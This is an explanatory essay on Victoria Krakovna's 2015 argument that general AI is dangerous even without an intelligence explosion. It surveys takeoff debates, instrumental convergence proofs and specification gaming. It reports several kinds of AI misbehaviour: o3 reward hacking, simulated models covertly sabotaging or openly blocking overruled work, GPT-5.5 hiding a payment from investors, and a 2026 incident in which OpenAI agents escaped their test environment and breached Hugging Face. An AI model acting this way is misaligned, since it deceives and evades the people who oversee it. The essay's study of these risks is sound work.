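# Victoria Krakovna's 2015 argument that general AI is dangerous without an intelligence explosion

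## The 2015 post and the debate over an intelligence explosion

General AI is AI that can do most tasks that humans can, unlike narrow AI, which does specific tasks such as playing chess. A long-standing worry is that general AI would set off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI builds better and better AI until it far surpasses human intelligence. In November 2015, Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher at Harvard, published a short post titled *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*. She argued that general AI would pose an existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) even if an intelligence explosion could never happen.

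Krakovna published the post on her own blog and then, on 30 November 2015, on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on large-scale technological risks that she had helped found the year before. Few people worked on AI risk then. Two of the main groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Krakovna went on to work on AI safety at DeepMind, and she is a core contributor to Shah and colleagues' *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI harms to humanity as a whole.

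### Good's explosion, and a small model of it

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Krakovna uses this line as her epigraph, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist who did most to develop the idea, quotes the whole paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Both omit Good's final condition, which a later essay reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation includes. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So even Good thought a good outcome depended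 on the machine's docility, which is separate from its speed.

Good's reasoning also skips a step. A machine that can design a better machine might still find each improvement smaller than the last. Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises a system's ability by one unit, and every later round gains r times as much as the round before it. After n rounds the total gain is:

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), for any r other than 1.

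With r = 0.5, the rounds add 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the total approaches 2 but never exceeds it. With r = 1, each round adds 1, so ten rounds add 10. An explosion requires r above 1. With r = 1.2, for example, ten rounds add about 26 and twenty add about 187.

But an r below 1 does not keep AI below human level. It means that the gains from self-improvement approach a ceiling, and the ceiling can sit anywhere. Put human ability at 100, start a system at 90, and let its first round gain 10. With r = 0.5 it ends up near 110, and with r = 0.9 near 190. Nothing has exploded in either case, and people now share the world with something more capable than they are. (The model also ignores whatever human researchers add by buying more chips or finding better methods, which could carry a system past 100 even if r were zero.)

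The value of r also doesn't determine how long any of this takes, since a round might last an hour or a decade. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with nuclear physics, where a similar number, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In the first human-made chain reaction, at Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

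Yudkowsky uses k to separate three futures: an "intelligence fizzle" below 1, a "combustion" slightly above 1, and an explosion far above it. A sceptic would expect to be safe in the fizzle, where an AI that invests w units of mental work in improving itself gets back only log(w). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the return is 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the next return only to 6.915. Engineers in this scenario can build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but few people want one because human labour is cheaper, and life goes on mostly as before. The low demand for such machines is an extra assumption, and the scenario's apparent safety depends largely on it. If human-level machines were instead cheap and useful but could not improve themselves explosively, the result would be roughly the world that Krakovna's post is about.

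### How the explosion became the standard case

Speculation about runaway machines is old, but *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, places the start of formal work on AI's existential risk in the 2000s. Much of the argument from that period relied on an intelligence explosion. The fullest debate on the subject was between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

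Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", informally called FOOM. He meant that a single system would become far smarter than anything else around, and that this would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. His main reason was that an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. Humans invented writing and science, but their brains stayed the same, whereas an AI working on its own code would be improving its own ability to invent. Natural selection, which has no insight, got from early hominids to modern humans without visibly slowing down, and the human brain is only about three times the size expected for a primate of our build. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that the search for better minds does not run into diminishing returns before the human level.

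He described Hanson as objecting to "local" where most critics objected to "fast". In fact Hanson objected to both, and called the speed the hardest part to believe. By his estimate, an AI that went from unimportant to ruling the world would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, and Yudkowsky seemed to be asking for that in about a week. (Yudkowsky replied that a week was wrong for growth on that scale, and that it might take some years just to bring the AI to the critical point.)

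Hanson argued against locality with the case of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood earlier than almost anyone what such tools would look like, but his team came nowhere near displacing the rest of the industry, and by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and small insights accumulate across a large community of builders and users. The crux between them seems to be whether intelligence comes mostly from a few deep ideas about design, which one project could find and use to get far ahead of everyone else, or mostly from a large stock of detail, in which case no project would get far ahead of the world it borrows from.

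Near the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that his case did not need a one-week FOOM, and that one lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project might keep its secret for that long. Speed mattered to both largely because it determined whether anyone else could respond in time. Hanson approved of someone working on the scenario, but he complained that people who overrated its likelihood would "divert too much attention from other important scenarios".

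Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion to a far wider readership with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI a takeoff, and classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. He also thought an explosion could give a single project a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as one large enough to allow complete world domination.

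Most later writers use two labels, "fast" (or "hard") for a sudden takeoff and "slow" (or "soft") for a gradual one. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains the practical difference. In a slow takeoff, people can test how systems slightly below human level behave and win government support, though the process is as messy and hard to control as politics and markets usually are. In a fast takeoff, there is little warning and no time for conventional wisdom to change.

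Some people made the case for safety research without relying on claims about an intelligence explosion. The closest in time to Krakovna's post were Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the article behind an open letter that drew nearly 7,000 signatures. They argue that long-term safety work is justified because efforts to build human-level AI have a non-negligible chance of succeeding, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Their argument does not depend on how quickly such an AI would then improve.

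### Did the sceptics argue from the explosion?

Krakovna argues against the view, which she attributes to "AI risk skeptics" in general without naming anyone, that an intelligence explosion "sounds like science-fiction and seems really unlikely", so there is not much to worry about. Some of the sceptics writing around that time fit this description better than others.

The economist Bryan Caplan comes closest to making the inference Krakovna objects to. In *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, which he wrote when the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate came out as an e-book, he describes a being that makes itself smarter, which lets it make itself smarter again, and then offers "two obvious reasons to yawn". But Caplan also doubts superintelligence itself. He agrees with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one came along, would arrive gradually and in many places at once, but he is surprised that Hanson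 finds superintelligence plausible at all.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, rejected the idea of a spontaneous intelligence explosion in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015). He mocked the notion that AI researchers are handling a kind of "Smartonium" that explodes once enough of it is in one place, and wrote that this is "not an accurate depiction of the risks of AI". He did not conclude that AI is safe. His wording assumes that AI has risks, and the second half of his title is "And How to Prevent One".

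Ernest Davis, another computer scientist, objected to Bostrom's book for a different reason. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* reports that Davis challenged the assumption that a large gain in intelligence would bring "a correspondingly large increase in power". His objection doesn't depend on how fast intelligence increases, and it is as much a problem for Krakovna's argument as for Bostrom's.

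The sceptics who later responded to Krakovna's post mostly did not address its central point. Three computer experts commented on it in Mind Matters' *Are we risking a planetary AI intelligence explosion?* (2019). Brendan Dixon objected that all her worries presuppose general AI, towards which he saw "little to no progress". Eric Holloway thought that AI was already near its peak because hardware was no longer improving as quickly as before. Jonathan Bartlett thought the danger was that people would trust machines to do things the machines cannot do. Dixon and Holloway did challenge a premise Krakovna needs, since her argument is about general AI, but progress since 2019 is strong evidence against both of them.

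Some critics did infer that general AI was not dangerous because they doubted an intelligence explosion, but this was less common among named critics than the post might suggest. Many doubted general AI altogether, or doubted that intelligence confers power, and the explosion was only the most quotable of the ideas they doubted.

### What the argument claims

The sceptic argues that there is little to worry about because there will be no intelligence explosion. This assumes, without saying so, that a catastrophe would require an explosion, and Krakovna rejects that assumption. She still calls an explosion "relatively likely", though she disagrees with Good's claim that it is inevitable.

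It may help to put this in terms of probability. Let E be an explosion and C a catastrophe, both assuming that someone builds general AI. Then:

P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(no E) × P(C given no E).

Krakovna argued in 2015 that general AI is dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. A sceptic who dismisses the risk because an explosion is unlikely assumes that general AI would be safe without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explosion has a 10% chance of happening and would end in catastrophe half the time. That contributes 5 percentage points of risk. If general AI also has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe without an explosion, the 90% chance of no explosion contributes another 9 points, which is most of the total. Krakovna gives no figures, so her argument doesn't establish how large the risk without an explosion is or how it compares with the risk from one.

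Her claim is therefore conditional, not a forecast of slow progress. The absence of an explosion doesn't imply slow progress anyway, as the r model shows. Some sceptics also claim that without an explosion AI will advance slowly enough for people to stay in control, and Krakovna replies to that view separately. She cited "median estimates around 2050" for the arrival of general AI, which now looks late, since many people in the field expect it within years.

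The body of the post is a list of six dangers that she thinks remain without an explosion:

1. **Human incentives.** Researchers, companies and governments all stand to gain from building the most powerful AI they can, as quickly as they can.
2. **Convergent instrumental goals.** Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any final goal, so advanced systems would tend to pursue both.
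3. **Unintended consequences.** A system can do exactly what its designers asked for and still not do what they wanted.
4. **Value learning is hard.** Common sense and ethics resist being put into code, and an optimiser may push whatever the programmers left out to an extreme.
5. **Value learning is insufficient.** An AI could understand human values perfectly and not adopt them.
6. **Containment is hard.** A general AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of machines, and researchers would be tempted to skip the precautions against this.

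Krakovna had drawn up much the same list in the slides for a talk, *AI risk* (2014). The first entry was the intelligence explosion, followed by instrumental goals, misspecified values, unintended consequences and human incentives. In the 2015 post, she in effect removes the first entry and examines whether the others still hold.

Dangers 2 to 5 are reasons to think that a general AI might end up pursuing a misaligned objective, one that differs from what its designers or users want. The entries on human incentives and containment cover why people would keep building such systems and why they might fail to contain one. The incentives entry also includes a claim about capability that the rest of the list relies on. Krakovna expects developers to keep improving AI until it hits physical limits, and she expects those limits, if they exist, to lie above human intelligence in many respects. This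 is the case of r below 1 with a high ceiling. The claim explains how AI systems could become more capable than people without an explosion, but it does not explain how they would turn greater ability into power over people, so Davis's objection still applies to that step.

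## Why an AI's goals could go wrong at any speed of progress

Four of the dangers on Krakovna's list concern an AI's goals. Her claim about instrumental goals was too strong as she worded it, and language models have made much of her claim about writing values into code outdated. The evidence for her other two claims is better now than it was in 2015.

### Staying on and gathering resources

Krakovna wrote that sufficiently advanced AI systems would by default develop drives such as self-preservation and resource acquisition, "independent of their objective function or design". An objective function is the rule that scores outcomes and so defines a system's aims. Her source was the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that even AI systems with harmless goals would behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully.

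Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If someone switches the robot off, it wins no more games, so actions that keep it running score higher. It also wins fewer games if someone rewrites its goal, so protecting the goal scores higher too. More computing power would improve its chess, which gives it a reason to acquire more. The robot would favor staying on even if nobody programmed in a fear of death, as long as it chooses actions by their effect on future wins and can predict what happens when someone unplugs it.

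Omohundro's claim was weaker than Krakovna's. He called the drives tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted", so he allowed that designers could counteract them. He also listed exceptions to the drive to preserve goals. For example, an agent might gain by giving itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so would leave it worse off, and letting its rivals see that desire, because the threat would deter them.

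Krakovna also pointed to a formal version of the argument, since published as Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the world into regions and let the agent's total score be the sum of its scores for each region. Resources from one region can pay for actions in another. Take a region h where people live. Let g be the amount by which resources from h would raise the agent's best possible score everywhere else, and let Δ be the most that the state of h itself can matter to the agent. If taking the resources pays back whatever it uses up, then every optimal plan takes them whenever:

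g > Δ.

Suppose the resources would raise the agent's score elsewhere from 100 to 130. The agent is then certain to take them unless the state of h can change its score by at least 30 points. If the agent is indifferent to h, Δ is zero, and any gain is enough to make it take the resources.

In their toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent doesn't care about the ten bits in region h, and there are ten 0s elsewhere, its best plan is to burn everything in h. If it does care about 1s in h, it rearranges h until at most one 0 remains. Neither outcome is likely to be what the inhabitants of h want.

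The proof assumes an agent that always finds the best plan and is not part of the world it acts on. Since nothing in the world can easily destroy such an agent, the model covers self-preservation only crudely, and the main result is about resources. The proof also doesn't support the phrase "independent of their objective function", because Δ depends on the agent's objective.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow works out what a perfectly rational superintelligence would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. For example, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

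Gallow does find a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose an agent can take prize A now, or wait and choose among B, C, D and E. If its desires for the five are random and independent, A is its favourite only 20% of the time, so it waits the other 80%. But this bias can work against survival. In another example, the agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and each time it survives it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so the bias favours playing. Gallow partly confirms only one item on the usual list, that agents would tend to preserve their desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even that, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

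These results depend on the random draw, and Gallow has said that this is the place to object. Developers want systems that get things done in the real world over weeks or months, and being switched off or short of resources is a setback for most goals of that kind. So the drives seem more likely in the AIs people would build than in a random mind. If so, they arise because of the objective, which is nearly the opposite of what Krakovna wrote.

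Krakovna and Kramar treat the subject more carefully in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it has learned one goal at random from the many that would have produced the same behaviour in training. Under any goal for which shutting down is best, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those repeatable states therefore makes carrying on the better choice. The swap doesn't change behaviour in training, so the new goal is as likely as the old one. With n repeatable states there are n such swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. That bound is half when n is 1 and 90% when n is 9.

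Besides the random draw, the proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that it gives heavy weight to future rewards, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cannot get from the new situation to anything it saw in training. The result covers only avoiding shutdown, not acquiring resources.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects this style of argument. His main target is an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Krakovna and Kramár build on. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. Counting states in the same way then implies that most goals favour counting sheep. If this result seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat counting sheep much like being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

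Thorstad's broader objection is that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it whatever the harm to others. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone who argues from "power is useful" to catastrophe has to show that an AI would care so little about everything else that it would disempower humanity to gain power. This seems the right objection to measure the argument against, and it means that instrumental goals are dangerous only in combination with a badly misaligned objective. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the thesis contains some truth but may not predict much about ordinary choices, where often no option clearly brings more power. The paper suggests the thesis will predict more about agents that have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

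### Getting what you asked for

Krakovna's example of an unintended consequence is an experiment from Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls in a steady rhythm, and they left the design to a genetic algorithm. The algorithm tried many candidate circuits on a real, configurable circuit board, scored their output, and made each new generation from altered copies of the best ones.

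The algorithm arrived at a circuit that output the right sort of oscillation, but the circuit was a makeshift radio picking up signals from nearby computers. Exhaustive testing showed that a long track in the circuit board was acting as the antenna, according to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002). The score depended only on the output, so the circuit didn't have to generate the oscillation itself to score well.

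The abstract reproduced in FoAM's *adaptive machines* gives three conditions that made this possible. The circuits ran in a real environment, the experimenters hadn't assigned fixed roles to the components, and the components were sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. A simulation that left out the neighbouring computers would have left out the shortcut too. Like the circuit, a general AI with broad access to the world could use things for purposes its designers never considered.

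In April 2018 Krakovna published a list of such cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective while defeating its purpose, and the list includes only behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Google DeepMind (2020) reported around 60 examples. The list shows that the problem is common across many kinds of system, but not how often any one system games its specification.

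Many of the well-known cases also involve very simple systems. Thorstad mentions an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded when it saw few dry ones. It put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. One might expect a system that understood the request to do better.

OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than a tomato-watering agent but still exploited flaws in how its work was scored, which suggests that understanding is not enough to prevent this behavior. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. One likely reason for the gap is that o3 could see how the scoring worked in the research tasks.

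### Leaving things out of the objective

Krakovna's claim that value learning is hard relies on a point by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. If an outcome depends on n variables and the objective covers only k of them, an optimiser will tend to push the remaining variables to extreme values, because it will give up any amount of a variable the objective omits for a tiny gain in one it includes.

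Her example is a self-driving car that someone tells to reach the airport as fast as possible. Say that the airport is 30 km away and the car's top speed is 200 km/h. At v km/h the trip takes 1,800/v minutes. This always falls as v rises, so the car drives at 200 km/h and arrives in 9 minutes. Now add a cost for danger of 0.0009v², measured in minutes:

cost = 1,800/v + 0.0009v².

The total of travel time and danger is lowest where its slope, −1,800/v² + 0.0018v, is zero. That gives v³ = 1,000,000, so the best speed is 100 km/h. The trip then takes 18 minutes and the danger adds 9, for a total of 27. At 200 km/h the total would be 9 + 36 = 45.

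This fixes the speed and nothing else. If a shortcut across a park reduces the distance to 28 km, the cost at 100 km/h falls to 16.8 + 9 = 25.8, so the car drives through the park. The formula has no term for people on the grass. (Russell's point doesn't apply to every omitted variable. The car has no reason to alter the colour of its seats, because that wouldn't save any time.)

In 2015 it was natural to imagine programmers adding such terms one by one. Language models have since learned much about human values from text, without anyone writing them down as a formula. Thorstad tested this with another of Russell's examples, a superintelligence that gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would consider doing this. GPT-4o answered that it would not,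 because the aim was to save lives and not to cause needless harm.

This is a serious objection to the 2015 argument. Krakovna did expect companies to build some common sense into products such as household robots, but she thought it might not be enough for general AI, and current models have far more of it than a household robot would need. Still, a good answer in a chat is weak evidence of how a system will act on a long task. Developers also still train models partly by rewarding measurable results, and any such measure leaves things out. o3 exploited such a gap. The difficulty now is less in getting an AI to understand what people value than in getting it to act accordingly.

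### Understanding values without adopting them

Krakovna argued that value learning is insufficient, because humans understand what evolution "selected" them for but don't make it their goal. Natural selection favoured a taste for sugar because sugar gave our ancestors energy to survive and reproduce. People now eat sweets that do nothing for their reproduction, and learning about evolution doesn't make them stop.

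The analogy is limited because AI developers have more control over training than evolution had over humans. Evolution has no intentions, and early humans had their tastes long before anyone could explain what it was selecting for. AI developers can describe what they want in the training data, inspect a model's behaviour partway through, and train it again. The analogy shows that a capable mind can understand the process that shaped it without adopting that process's "goal", but not that training usually has this result.

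CoinRun, a video game that Krakovna and Kramar discuss, gives a cleaner example. The reward for reaching the coin was correct throughout, but in training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Unlike the people in the sugar example, though, this agent presumably had no representation of what its designers wanted.

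o3 did seem to know. When METR asked it, after it had cheated on tasks, whether its behaviour fitted the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times.

The best recent evidence on more serious misbehaviour comes from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve frontier models in a fictional AI company, with 20 runs each. Each model works as a research agent on a project that would remove a trained model's internal representations of introspection. It has objected to the project for that reason, and its managers have overruled it. The simulation tests whether it complies, refuses, interferes openly, or secretly changes the work while presenting the result as genuine.

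Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in a total of 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team.

The value of such tests is disputed because the settings are contrived. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and tuned this scenario on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test. A model that suspects this may be playing the part the story seems to call for. Covert sabotage was about as common in runs with such remarks (7 of 12) as in runs without them (4 of 8), but these numbers are too small to settle whether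 suspicion affected the behavior, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

We therefore can't infer from the 11 runs how often Gemini would sabotage real work, which could be almost never. But they do show that a widely used model can deceive the people it works for when it disagrees with them strongly enough. Its motive was a moral concern about the welfare of AI models, not an alien goal. Gemini had apparently picked up this human value and let it override another, honesty towards its operators.

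In another of their simulations, a founder closing his company wants help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the payment from the company's records. In another, it recognised that the figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. The model could evidently recognise the problem, but it didn't reliably act on it.

### What changes as systems become more capable

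None of this depends on an intelligence explosion. The CoinRun agent and the evolved radio did not improve themselves, and o3 reached its level of ability through ordinary human research. An AI that took thirty years to become as capable as a human could have the same flawed objective as one that took a week.

Capability matters more than speed, and it affects the four dangers differently. Instrumental goals become more of a problem as capability grows, because a system's reasons for staying on matter only if it can foresee a shutdown and has some means of preventing it. In Krakovna and Kramár's model, an agent that can reach more repeatable states has a larger n, and increasing n from 9 to 99 raises the guaranteed minimum share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown from 90% to 99%.

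Specification gaming can also get worse as a system becomes more capable. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a system that learns to play a video game for points. If it becomes good enough to find glitches that give very high scores, it will exploit them instead of playing the game its programmers had in mind.

Greater capability can both help and hurt when an AI's goal omits something people care about. A smarter car is better at guessing that its passengers don't want it to drive through a park, but it can also find more shortcuts that nobody thought to rule out. Even if it understands its passengers' values, it may not adopt them. Better understanding may also make a failure harder to detect, since a model that can recognise a test can behave differently in one.

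## Whether gradual progress would keep humans in control

A flawed objective does little harm if people notice it and correct it in time. Some of the sceptics Krakovna was answering expected that people would have that time without an intelligence explosion. A later essay, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, similarly argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one. It also argues that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, presumably because safety researchers can then study systems similar to the dangerous ones.

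### Why Krakovna thought time would not be enough

Krakovna doubted that people would make good use of the time gradual progress would give them. Even if progress were slow, someone at every stage would have an incentive to build a stronger system. Holding back would require developers to coordinate, which people are often bad at. She thought that even if most developers agreed on a limit, bad actors or "zealous researchers" could easily exceed it.

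To illustrate the zeal, she quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning: "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The remark had appeared days earlier in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom. At a Royal Society conference in London, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but that the real reason was the appeal of discovery. The answer reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who had said much the same about the atomic bomb.

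Hinton was therefore explaining why he worked on something he expected governments to misuse. He wasn't describing a project its makers could no longer control, and he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. His remark still supports Krakovna's point about motives, because he foresaw harm and kept working.

Krakovna also had a practical concern about containment, which means keeping an AI system from acting outside the environment it was given. If a general AI copied itself onto thousands of machines, people might be unable to shut it down, so she advised developers to keep any system near general intelligence off the internet. She expected this to be hard, because large systems run on computing clusters or in the cloud, and so inconvenient that many developers would be tempted to skip it.

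Finally, she thought governments and universities respond so slowly that they might fail to keep up even with an AI that took "months or even years" to reach or pass human level. Her arguments mean that slow progress alone wouldn't keep people in control of an AI, though they don't prove that people would lose control.

### How slow is "slow"?

The usual measure of a slow takeoff comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If g is the steady annual growth rate that doubles output in four years, then:

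(1 + g)⁴ = 2, so g = 2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.19.

Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the world economy's current rate, an economy would grow only about 13% in four years and take about 23 years to double. In Christiano's slow takeoff, a one-year doubling could follow right after the four-year doubling.

AI Impacts, a research group, compares Christiano's measure of takeoff speed with Bostrom's older categories. Christiano's slow takeoff would mostly count as moderate in Bostrom's categories, and it is close to the "months or even years" that Krakovna had in mind. Someone who finds slow takeoff reassuring because they imagine decades of adjustment is imagining something much slower than what Christiano describes.

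Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the economy.

However, *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test. If most of the economy stays at 100 while the part driven by AI grows tenfold every year, from 0.2 to 2, then 20, then 200, total output goes from about 100 to 102, 120 and 300. Output more than doubles in the final year with no four-year doubling before it, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. People watching AI itself would have had plenty of warning, but little of it would have shown up in economic statistics.

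Gradual progress may also lack an obvious place to stop. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares a fast takeoff to the first nuclear explosion, which some feared might ignite the atmosphere. That danger would have come suddenly, at a clear threshold, so people had a reason to assess it before going ahead. If capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without weighing the risk.

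### The pandemic as a test case

Krakovna returned to the question in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). A slow takeoff should let people learn from experience with weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree early enough that the problem is serious. She argued that the covid-19 pandemic offered the same three advantages and that most of the world's institutions wasted them.

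Governments had experience of earlier epidemics such as SARS, but the lessons did not apply well to covid-19, which differed in some ways, including its spread by people without symptoms. General AI might likewise differ from weaker AI in ways that make older precautions ineffective. Western countries also had at least a month of warning while the virus was spreading in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. Krakovna found this discouraging because the precautions were cheap and the risk was widely recognised, while the risk from general AI is less tangible.

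Consensus about the danger of COVID-19 came late. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu", so anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was agreement and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, partly because people can keep deciding that each new advance is "not real AI".

Krakovna concluded that slow takeoff might not be much safer than fast takeoff unless more competent institutions existed by the time general AI arrived. She acknowledged that the upheaval of a slow takeoff might produce better institutions, but it might instead break the old ones before anyone had built replacements.

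Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in his AI alignment newsletter and was later first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, thought the comparison with the pandemic was too pessimistic. The pandemic had raised many new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas he expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI became more powerful. Most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for covid-19 but, in his view, would be quick enough for a takeoff lasting years. He also thought developers could prevent a failure by solving the problem before they deployed a powerful system, while governments facing a new virus could only limit the damage.

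Krakovna agreed that there were important differences, but she didn't accept all the ones Shah named. She thought the pandemic posed few new problems, since a shortage of protective equipment was easy to predict. She also thought people could do more to prevent pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals that carry viruses and making laboratories more secure. Another reader objected that governments had failed at familiar problems too, and Shah conceded that this weakened his point about novelty.

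Shah's point about timing seems the strongest of the three, but it assumes that institutions would start work at the first warning. In 2020 an obvious crisis forced them to act, and Shah noted that AI might not bring a comparable crisis.

Krakovna revisited the post after the Omicron variant appeared and still generally endorsed the analogy. She added new failures, including Britain's delay in locking down against the Alpha variant because the government did not want to "cancel Christmas". But countries had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her "some hope" that institutions improve with practice, at least when a warning resembles an earlier one, and that they could learn from disasters with narrow AI.

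Krakovna has also examined the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's capabilities suddenly extend to many new domains while the methods that kept its goals aligned stop working. Even if progress had been gradual until then, the lessons from earlier systems would stop applying when people most needed them.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the company's test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The incident is relevant to Krakovna's argument mainly because of how long people took to notice it.

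*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started testing one of the models on 7 May. By late May, a team inside the company had seen agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the company dealt with a related problem in its own systems, thought it had fixed it and resumed training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*.

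The agents entered Hugging Face on 9 July, twelve days after the alert. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI had connected the breach with its own evaluation only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

This looks a lot like February 2020. There were several warnings, and stopping the evaluation would have been an easy response. The people who missed the warnings worked at a leading AI company and were better placed to understand them than any government.

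Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it paused some work on models, delayed the release of one called Astra, and said it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". A version of Astra was out by early December.

The reaction outside the company was mixed. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) presented the breach as a reason to regulate. A few days later, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach implied.

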